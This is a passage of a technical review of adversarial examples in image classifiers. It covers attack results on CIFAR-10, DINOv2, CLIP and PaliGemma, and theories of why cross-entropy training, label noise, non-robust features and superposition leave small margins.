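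Random noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.194 per value, or 50 steps out of 255, to push one such picture in six across the boundary. A person would see that as heavy grain. The noise has a total length of about 10.8, which is 55 times that of the attacker's perturbation. This ratio is about the square root of 3,072, the number of values in each picture, so the gap between random and chosen changes widens as pictures get more pixels.

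The calculation is a rough guide because real boundaries curve, a picture has several rival classes around it, and some pictures lie much closer to a boundary than average. It agrees with results on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. The WideResNet-28-10 that scored 0.00% under AutoAttack classifies 73.46% of the corrupted pictures correctly, even though some of the noise is stronger than 8/255 per value.

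### How confident the errors are, and who chooses them

Networks trained with cross-entropy tend to be somewhat overconfident even on ordinary pictures. Hu and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy) of 2.8 percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

Under attack, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy can be close to 100 percentage points. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that one network misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a similar network misclassified 87.15% of attacked images and gave the wrong classes an average probability of 96.6%. These networks are old and the perturbation budgets were large, but the usual attack gives no reason to expect modest confidence today. PGD on cross-entropy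 keeps raising the loss after the predicted class changes, until its steps run out. This drives the true class's probability towards zero and usually shifts most of it to one other class.

A search for the smallest perturbation stops at the decision boundary, where the true class and its rival have equal probabilities, so neither can exceed 50%. Attackers can largely control how confident the error is by using more of the perturbation budget to move past the boundary. Rejecting every prediction below, say, 90% confidence would therefore stop the smallest perturbations but do little against an attacker willing to use larger ones.

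The attacker can usually also choose which wrong class the network predicts. In the 2017 paper that introduced the logit-difference loss, Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and succeeded on every attempt, even with the hardest target for each picture. On CIFAR-10, the easiest target needed an average L-infinity change of about 0.009 and the hardest about 0.019 (just under 5/255). The average picture could therefore be misclassified as any of the nine other classes within the usual budget of 8/255. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier shown something similar for a network with many more classes, by altering pictures so that it classified them all as ostriches.

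### Perturbations made for another network

In the attacks described so far, the attacker knows the network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained separately. This transfer lets an attacker make perturbations on a substitute network without access to the target.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, images perturbed with PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 cut the accuracy of AKOrN, a network of coupled oscillating units, from 84.99% to 67.05%. The accuracy of a version first trained on unlabelled images fell from 86.81% to 70.59%. In each case, the attack caused errors on about one in five of the images the network had classified correctly. Both targets work very differently from a ResNet, so attacks probably transfer more often between two ordinary networks.

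The same experiment may contain an exception to the zeros above. Neither oscillating network was trained on attacked pictures, yet the paper reports robust accuracy of 64.98% for the first and 76.63% for the second, using the version of AutoAttack meant for networks with a random component. The second figure is too high, because transferred pictures alone reduced that network's accuracy to 70.59%. The robustness is also fragile, since giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but lowered robust accuracy to 0.03%. How much of the robustness is real will remain unclear until someone designs an attack for these networks.

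Whether a perturbation still works after the image is altered depends partly on how the attacker computed it. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2, a large-scale vision model from Meta, and then altered the attacked images before classifying them. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Mirroring the images left to right restored it to 31.45%, and JPEG compression restored it to 52.69%, so a large part of the perturbation worked only on the exact pixels for which PGD had computed it. A second attack with the same budget of 3/255 averaged its gradients over many randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies of each image. Against this attack, mirroring recovered 1.18% and JPEG compression 2.75%.

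### Larger models and more data

The baselines on RobustBench are modest networks by current standards. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best models trained without attacked inputs reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. That comparison covers only clean accuracy, and a model that makes almost no ordinary mistakes might conceivably also have larger margins.

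Tests of large models from 2026 give no sign of it. Belousov and colleagues used the small version of DINOv2, which had learned general-purpose features from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, with a simple classifier on top. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, 50 steps of PGD at 3/255 took accuracy from 94.89% to 0.00%. The damage was not limited to classification:

| Task for DINOv2 | Measure | No attack | PGD at 3/255 |
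|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | accuracy (%) | 94.89 | 0.00 |
| Marking out objects | overlap with the correct regions (%) | 79.26 | 10.50 |
| Estimating depth | error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Finding pictures of the same place | mean average precision (%) | 84.46 | 0.46 |

In the last task, the attack used no class labels. It pushed the features of the altered picture away from those of the original.

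CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class and taking the best match, so it can classify a new dataset without further training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) attacked the original model with 100 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. Accuracy fell from 67.41% to 3.78% on ImageNet, from 88.18% to 7.62% on CIFAR-10, and from 62.81% to 2.94% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the attack made CLIP misclassify about 94% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

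The damage varied between datasets. CLIP's accuracy fell from 97.09% to 33.46% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as "cat" and "ship", and from 42.81% to 0.20% on Stanford Cars, where the classes are individual car models. It also fell from 40.99% to 0.04% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with only ten classes, so narrow classes probably don't fully explain the near-zero results. Clean accuracy was already low on both Stanford Cars and EuroSAT, and images that are hard to classify tend to lie near a decision boundary.

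*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tested the original CLIP on samples of 1,000 images from each of several datasets and found that it had no robustness to perturbations of 2/255 or 4/255.

Attacks also reduce the accuracy of models that answer questions about pictures. Belousov and colleagues attacked the vision part of PaliGemma, a Google model that combines an image network with a language model. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 95.94% to 82.44% under PGD and to 70.97% under the attack that uses transformed copies. On questions that ask for a number, accuracy fell from 72.69% to 50.29% and 32.44% under the same two attacks. These falls are smaller, but the attacks only distorted the image features and didn't use the question or the correct answer. Guessing also gets many yes-or-no questions right. An attack aimed at a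 particular answer would probably reduce accuracy further.

None of these large models is a plain classifier trained from start to finish on one-hot class labels. DINOv2 learned its features without labels. CLIP was trained with a cross-entropy loss, but its "classes" are the captions in the same batch. Their failure shows that margins can be tiny without one-hot class labels, although such labels could still make margins smaller than they need to be. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* includes a small controlled comparison. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way kept 0.31% accuracy under attack, and one that first learned from unlabelled pictures kept 0.17%.

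### Natural corruption is a separate failure

Fog in a photograph, or a drawing in place of a photograph, can also mislead a classifier. Corruption tests count errors under changes fixed in advance, whereas an adversarial attack searches within its budget for a change that causes an error. The same network can do tolerably on corruption tests and fail completely under attack. The standard WideResNet-28-10 scored 73.46% on CIFAR-10-C and classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the heaviest fog, which alters many pixels by much more than 8/255. A standard ResNet-50 scored 39.48% on ImageNet-C, the corresponding test for ImageNet, and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

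Defences against attack do not reliably help with corruption either. On the same foggy pictures, three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%, far below the standard network. Fog is an unfavourable case, however, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

Scale has a clearer benefit here. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The study altered colours, laid geometric patterns over pictures, manipulated objects, and used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Despite the title, it ran no gradient attacks and set no limit on the size of the changes. It counted how many of each model's originally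 correct classifications became wrong.

With $N$ training pictures, the average error rate in percent followed roughly

$$55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} N .$$

Each tenfold increase in data lowers it by about 3.2 points. The formula gives a fall from about 36% at 1.2 million pictures to about 23% at 22 billion. Some of that fall is due to model size, since the models with more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a fall of 13.4 points. People still did better on the geometric patterns. Six volunteers averaged above 93% accuracy even at the heaviest setting, while most of the models compared with them often deteriorated sharply starting at the lightest.

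The largest version of DINOv2 was the most robust of the 36 models, with an average error rate of 10.3%. PGD reduced the accuracy of the small version of the same model from 94.89% to 0.00% with changes of at most three brightness steps.

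## Why fitting one-hot labels can leave small margins

Researchers have proposed several causes for the tiny margins that standard training leaves on colour photographs. The shape of the cross-entropy loss helps explain why margins grow so slowly during training, and a one-hot label cannot indicate that an image's class is uncertain. Most of the other proposed causes would remain under a different loss.

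### The drift towards a large margin

Since cross-entropy has no finite minimum once a network classifies every training picture correctly, the weights that training approaches depend on gradient descent itself. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, solved the simplest case. It has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a linear score $w \cdot x$ with no added constant. The data are linearly separable: some $w$ gives every training example a score of the right sign. With a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

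$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector for which $y_n\, \hat{w} \cdot x_n \geq 1$ holds for every training example. For almost every dataset $\rho(t)$ stays bounded while $\log t$ keeps growing, so $w(t)$ turns towards the direction of $\hat{w}$.

The direction of $\hat{w}$ has the largest possible L2 margin. The distance from $x_n$ to the boundary is $y_n\, w \cdot x_n / \|w\|_2$. For $\hat{w}$ the smallest numerator is 1, so the smallest distance is $1/\|\hat{w}\|_2$, and no shorter vector keeps every numerator at least 1. Support vector machines compute the same $\hat{w}$ directly.

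The exponential in the loss produces this drift. An example whose score has the right sign and size $s$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-s}$, so an example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient, and each step moves the boundary away from them. Soudry and colleagues similarly prove that, for cross-entropy with $K$ classes, the weight vectors approach the set with the smallest total squared length for which the true logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1.

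Gradient descent on cross-entropy favours large margins, which makes the tiny margins of real networks more puzzling. Part of the explanation is that the margin approaches its best possible value very slowly. The gap between the two shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps. The gap after a thousand steps takes a million steps to halve and a trillion to halve again. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same rate for large constant step sizes.

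Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, but the length of the weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out pictures fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, and it kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. They did not measure margins in this experiment.

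Even a very small non-linear network can be this slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The training set was two numbers, $-1$ from one class and $1$ from the other, so the best boundary is at 0. Late in training, the boundary is at

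$$x^\star = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2},$$

where $w_1, w_2$ are the neurons' weights and $b_1, b_2$ their added constants. The numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows only like $\log t$. Unless the starting weights happen to balance exactly, the boundary therefore approaches 0 no faster than $1/\log t$. In simulations with standard starting weights, it was often slower still.

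The optimiser also affects the margin. Soudry and colleagues show that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, can converge to a separator without the largest L2 margin. Unlike plain gradient descent, coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends towards weights with a small sum of absolute values. For a linear classifier, this maximises the L-infinity margin, which is the one that matters for an 8/255 budget.

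The slow rate comes from cross-entropy's gradient, which decays exponentially as the fit improves, but that is a weak argument for replacing the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines how the result changes for losses that decay at other rates. According to Soudry and colleagues' summary of the follow-up findings, losses that decay only polynomially do not reach the largest-margin separator, and exponential decay may give the fastest convergence. Rescaling the steps speeds up convergence for linear classifiers, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could overshoot in a network and permanently switch off neurons.

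### A large margin in the wrong space

Gradient descent could reach the largest margin and still leave a network fragile, because the margin in the theorem need not be a distance between pictures. The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier whose inputs are features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the picture. If those features stop changing during training and separate the classes, Soudry and colleagues' result applies to the last layer and gives a large margin in feature space.

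Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, $u = \pm 1$ and $v = \pm 0.01$, whose signs always match the label. A network whose only feature is $1{,}000v$ has a feature margin of 10, while one whose only feature is $u$ has a feature margin of 1. With the same last-layer weight, the first network has the lower cross-entropy. But changing $v$ by slightly more than 0.01 flips its prediction, while no change smaller than 1 flips the second network's. More generally, if the earlier layers can stretch a small change by a factor of up to $S$, which standard training does not limit, a feature margin of $M$ guarantees a pixel margin of only $M/S$.

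The theory for whole networks uses a third kind of margin, the normalised margin. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Training pushes them towards weights that classify every example with a score of at least 1 and have a small total length across all layers. For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is a lower bound on L2 robustness, but a network with the largest possible normalised margin can still be far less robust than another network.

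Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Their inputs have $d$ values and length $\sqrt{d}$, the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, and both classes make up a fixed share of the data. They proved two results:

- A robust network exists. It gives each training example its own neuron, and changing its answer on any example takes a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.
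- Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, once it classifies all $m$ examples correctly, approaches a network that a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ defeats. The same perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, works on every example.

For $d = 3{,}072$ and 1,000 exactly perpendicular examples, the robust network withstands perturbations of length up to nearly 14. The best linear classifier has a margin of $\sqrt{3{,}072/1{,}000}$, about 1.75, and its weights point along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. A perturbation along this same direction can change the trained network's prediction, and the length needed is within a constant factor of 1.75. The trained network is therefore about as fragile as a linear classifier, even though it has enough neurons to protect each example separately.

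This perturbation depends only on the training data, so it would also fool any other one-hidden-layer network trained on the same data with gradient descent. This is consistent with how perturbations transfer between real networks. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) also proves that training can lead two-layer ReLU networks to fragile solutions.

The main theorem requires fewer training examples than input values, and the examples must be nearly perpendicular to one another. CIFAR-10 meets neither condition, since it has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each and the images are far from perpendicular. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of perturbation still changed the classification of almost all examples in much larger datasets, and that wider networks did not need larger perturbations. The proofs cover the exponential loss and the logistic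 loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. They leave open whether training with another loss would find the robust network.

### Data confined to a few dimensions

The linear score in Soudry and colleagues' theorem has no added constant, but practical classifiers have one. Gradient descent treats this constant, $b$, as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Gradient descent therefore approaches the separator with the smallest $\|w\|_2^2 + b^2$, whereas the largest margin requires the smallest $\|w\|_2^2$ alone. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) works out how much this can reduce the margin when the data lie in a low-dimensional affine subspace, such as a line or plane that need not pass through the origin.

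Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be perpendicular unit vectors along which the data do not vary, so that every training point of either class has the same value $\Delta_k$ in direction $r_k$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible margin. Scale the learned boundary $w \cdot x + B = 0$ so that the closest scores of the two classes differ by 2. Then the learned margin is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}} .$$

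The directions $r_k$ cause the loss of margin. All the points have the same value along each $r_k$, so a weight there cannot help separate the classes, but it can supply part of the constant offset. Gradient descent splits the offset between the constant term and these weights, which gives $w$ a component of $B\Delta_k$ along each $r_k$ and tilts the boundary.

Take one training point of the first class at $(21, 1)$ and one of the second at $(19, 1)$. Both lie on the horizontal line at height 1. Two boundaries give them scores of $+1$ and $-1$:

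| Boundary | $w$ | $b$ | $\|w\|_2^2 + b^2$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, $x_1 = 20$ | (1, 0) | −20 | 401 | 1 |
| Tilted, $x_1 - 10x_2 = 10$ | (1, −10) | −10 | 201 | 0.10 |

Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the tilted boundary, which has a tenth of the possible margin. Here $\gamma = 1$, $B = -10$ and $\Delta = 1$, so the formula gives this margin exactly, $1/\sqrt{101}$. If an attacker raises the second value of $(21, 1)$ from 1 to 1.11, the score drops from 1 to $-0.1$. The second value never varied in training, so no training example penalised the large weight on it.

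The loss of margin depends on where the data lie. Subtracting the average point first moves the two points to $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which makes $B$ zero and gives the boundary the full margin. Moving the original points up to height 100 instead restores 98% of the full margin. Nar and colleagues argue that fewer dimensions make a poor margin more likely, because the sum of the $\Delta_k^2$ grows. In this example, however, $B$ shrinks as $\Delta$ grows, and the loss of margin nearly disappears.

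Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy can give the same tilted boundary. With targets of $+1$ and $-1$, gradient descent started from zero weights finds the shortest weight vector that fits both points, and that vector defines this boundary. Nar and colleagues write that other common losses can also produce poor margins, because they too leave some directions unpenalised.

The theorem's condition is realistic for network features, judging by a four-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, whose last layer takes 84 features as input. When the network was trained using gradient descent with momentum, the features of the training images lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With Adam, or with a layer that normalises the features, 20 dimensions captured almost all of the variation. Again, though, a small margin in feature space is not the same as a small margin in pixel space.

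Their alternative, differential training, applies the loss to differences between the features of opposite-class pairs. With a logistic loss on these differences, a linear classifier provably reaches the largest margin. In a neural network, the same loss did not give a large margin in pixel space, and Nar and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers amplified small changes too much. They switched to a squared loss that keeps each difference in score near 1. In classifying planes against horses from CIFAR-10, this network reached 94.65% clean accuracy, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy, and was much more accurate under PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack.

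This experiment does not isolate the cause named in the theorem, because the version closest to the theorem did not work and the version that worked also changed the type of loss. The robustness gain is also provisional, because the experiment did not include AutoAttack or an attack designed for the new loss.

### Memorised label errors

A classifier that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few wrong labels can make a whole region of inputs vulnerable to attack, even if the classifier remains accurate on ordinary inputs.

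Their Theorem 1 covers the inputs with a finite set of balls of radius $\rho$, with centres in a set $\zeta$. Every ball contains inputs of a single true class. Together the balls contain at least a share $c_1$ of the data, and each contains at least its part of a share $c_2$:

$$P\Big[\bigcup_{s \in \zeta} B_\rho(s)\Big] \geq c_1, \qquad P[B_\rho(s)] \geq \frac{c_2}{|\zeta|} \text{ for every } s \in \zeta,$$

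with $c_1 \geq c_2 > 0$. Someone draws $m$ training examples and flips each label independently with probability $\eta$. If

$$m \geq \frac{|\zeta|}{\eta\, c_2} \log \frac{|\zeta|}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier that fits all $m$ labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at a budget of $2\rho$. Adversarial error here is the share of inputs for which some point within the budget gets the wrong class.

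Suppose there are 100 balls, 1% of labels are flipped, $c_2 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The theorem then requires

$$m \geq \frac{100}{0.01} \times \log 2{,}000 \approx 76{,}000$$

examples. The argument behind it is short:

1. A training example lands in a particular ball and has a flipped label with probability 1 in 10,000.
2. Among 76,000 examples, each ball receives about 7.6 mislabelled ones on average. The chance that it receives none is about 1 in 2,000.
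3. The chance that any of the 100 balls receives none is therefore at most 5%.
4. Two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball to a mislabelled training example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

Since $c_2 = 1$ forces $c_1 = 1$, the adversarial error is 100%. About 760 wrong labels cause this error, even if the classifier is right at every other point. With only 10,000 examples, about 63 of the 100 balls would contain a mislabelled example.

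The theorem holds for any loss and any type of classifier, but its implications depend heavily on $\rho$. Two different photographs of a dog usually differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel, so balls small enough for the usual budget would each contain very few photographs, and it would take an enormous number of balls to cover the data. Memorised labels alone are therefore unlikely to explain why standard networks score zero under attack on CIFAR-10. Sanyal and colleagues agree that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them.

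Their experiments show the effect where the theorem's conditions hold. In a toy version of MNIST, they took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When the added noise was weak, the network could not separate the copies well enough to memorise the flipped labels, and both ordinary and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger noise, it fitted every label, and for a range of flip rates the test error stayed close to zero while the error under PGD jumped. The successful attacks ended up near mislabelled examples of the other class. Early in training, before the network had fitted the flipped labels, far fewer attacks succeeded. On the full MNIST dataset, random labels also raised the error under PGD much faster than the ordinary test error.

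In another MNIST experiment, Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the training labels. A standard network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were randomised. But the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the randomised labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 had randomised labels. Roughly 8,100 of these labels were wrong, since some random draws hit the correct class, and the network must have fitted about 7,000 of the wrong ones.

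Real datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 already contain label errors, which Sanyal and colleagues found by inspecting the training examples that adversarially trained networks misclassified. Standard networks had fitted these errors. Adversarially trained networks also misclassified unusual pictures with correct labels, which resemble errors because few similar examples share their label. In a two-dimensional test with circles of different sizes, standard networks classified every circle correctly but left very small margins around many of them, whereas adversarially trained networks misclassified some small circles and left larger margins around the large ones. Removing every label error would therefore not eliminate small margins.

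In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that for linear regression, the same conditions that make the ordinary error vanish can make the adversarial error grow without limit. They studied the shortest weight vector that fits the data, with inputs that vary weakly in a very large number of directions.

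Suppose, for example, that each of 10,000 training targets contains noise of typical size 0.1, and that each input has a component of length 1 spread over a million weak directions. With so many directions, different examples' components are nearly perpendicular. The model can then fit each example's noise with a weight of about 0.1 along that example's own component.

- On a new input, the 10,000 small effects mostly cancel, and the typical error they cause is only 0.01.
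- The squared length of all these weights together is $10{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 100$, so their length is 10. An attacker who moves an input by 0.1 in their direction shifts the prediction by 1, a hundred times the typical error.

Without noise in the targets, the fitted weight vector is never longer than the true one, so Hao and Zhang conclude that the model stays robust. They extend the vulnerability result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. For ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors, they find conditions under which no penalty strength keeps both errors small.

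Hao and Zhang used squared error, so their result confirms that the harm comes from fitting noise and does not require cross-entropy. The format of the labels still matters. If three of four annotators call a picture a cat and the fourth calls it a dog, a one-hot label taken from the fourth is wrong, and training will push the model to fit it. A soft label recording all four answers would still favour the right class.

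### Predictive but fragile features

A perfectly labelled dataset could still lead to small margins if some of its most useful patterns are easy to alter. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from pictures to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

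$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes with normal distributions. An example with two independently varying values per picture illustrates the trade-off. The first value averages $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

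| Values used | Accuracy (%) | Distance from a class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1 | 1 |
| Both, weighted for best accuracy | 98.7 | 0.125 |

The second value is the better predictor because it varies so little within each class. The most accurate classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first, and an attacker needs only an eighth of the perturbation. Cross-entropy and squared error lead to the same boundary over this distribution because both reward accuracy without accounting for the attacker.

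To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels:

1. Take a training picture, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, for example "cat".
2. Perturb the picture slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
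4. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the stricter version. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real pictures.

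The stricter version, with fixed wrong labels, addresses an objection to the random one. A perturbation towards "cat" might slightly strengthen visible cat-like features, and a network could learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that found a small effect of this kind. In the stricter version, visible features hurt the new network's accuracy on the ordinary test set, so this small effect would not easily explain the 43.7% accuracy it reached there.

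They also tried to remove the fragile features. They started from unrelated pictures and altered them until an adversarially trained network extracted the same features from them as from the original training pictures. Standard training on the altered pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they used a standard network to build the pictures instead, the result again had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduced both findings. Ordinary training can therefore yield a robust network if the data contain suitable features, but this method still depends on adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network had to select those features.

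This account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since separately trained networks learn many of the same useful patterns. The network designs that learned most from the fixed-wrong-label pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made on a ResNet-50. However, the account does not cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases adversarial bugs.

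These features would be just as useful if cross-entropy were replaced with another loss that rewards only accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss still produces a fragile one. The choice of classes could matter, because whether a feature is useful depends on the label it has to predict.

### Superposition

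Fragility could also come from the way a network stores its features. A layer with 20 neurons can have at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most pictures, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Because the directions overlap, when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once.

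An attacker can shift a target feature by activating many features that each overlap with it slightly. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker can make a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Putting all of it into one feature shifts the target by 0.05. Spreading it evenly activates each feature by only 0.05, but the 100 small effects add up to a shift of 0.5.

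Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and then reconstruct them. The share of active features in the training data varied across networks. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them in superposition and were more vulnerable to perturbations of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability dipped at one point in this trend, where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

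The evidence for real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate a layer's activity with a few active features from a large list. The autoencoders were more accurate on the layers of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than on those of a standard one, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition. PGD also raised the number of active features per image in the last block of layers from about 126 to 351, while the one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

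These results fit the superposition account but do not establish it for real networks. Adversarial training might discourage fragile features for the reason that Ilyas and colleagues give, and a network with fewer features to store would then need less superposition. In that case, the improvement in the autoencoders would be a side effect of robustness. Gorton and Lewis accept that other causes may contribute and that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes.

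The two accounts can overlap. If the useful patterns in the data determine which features a network stores and how it arranges them, separately trained networks could share both the patterns and the interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports this link. In toy models and vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, correlations and sparsity in the data shaped the arrangement of features, and that arrangement helped predict when attacks transfer and which classes are most vulnerable. The experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

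Gorton and Lewis's small networks are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error and use no class labels, so superposition can arise without cross-entropy or one-hot targets. Labels may still affect superposition indirectly, because a network that has to separate more classes may need to store more features in the same space.

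## How the number of classes affects vulnerability

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, so adding classes can lower robust accuracy even if the existing boundaries stay where they are. Suppose each wrong class lies within the perturbation budget for 10% of pictures, independently of the others. With one wrong class, the attack fails on 90% of pictures. With nine, it fails on $0.9^9$, or 39%, and with 99, on about 0.003%. In practice the classes are not independent, because a picture near one boundary is often near others too, so the real effect is probably smaller.

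More classes also mean more labels in training, so the network has to learn more boundaries, which could shift the boundary between two of the original classes. Most experiments change the number of possible wrong answers and the number of training labels together, which makes it hard to tell which one affects vulnerability.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit on robustness that tightens as the number of classes grows. They assume that pictures come from a generator $g$, a function that turns a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture. The numbers are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The generator has to be smooth, so that a small step in $z$ changes the picture only a little:

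$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \leq \omega(\|z - z'\|_2),$$

where $\omega$ is an increasing function. The classifier can be anything at all.

Let $\eta$ be the size of the perturbation and $s = \omega^{-1}(\eta)$ the corresponding distance in latent space. If the classifier gives each of its $K$ answers equally often, the share of pictures whose answer some perturbation of size $\eta$ can change is at least

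$$1 - K\,\Phi(-(a_K + s)), \qquad \Phi(a_K) = 1 - \frac{1}{K},$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Each class occupies a region of latent space with probability $1/K$.
2. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a region of given probability has the fewest points near its edge when it is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.
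3. With two classes, that boundary runs through the centre of the distribution. With ten, it lies 1.28 standard deviations out. The density falls off faster there, so more of the class is close to the boundary.
4. Adding up the vulnerable part of every class gives the formula.

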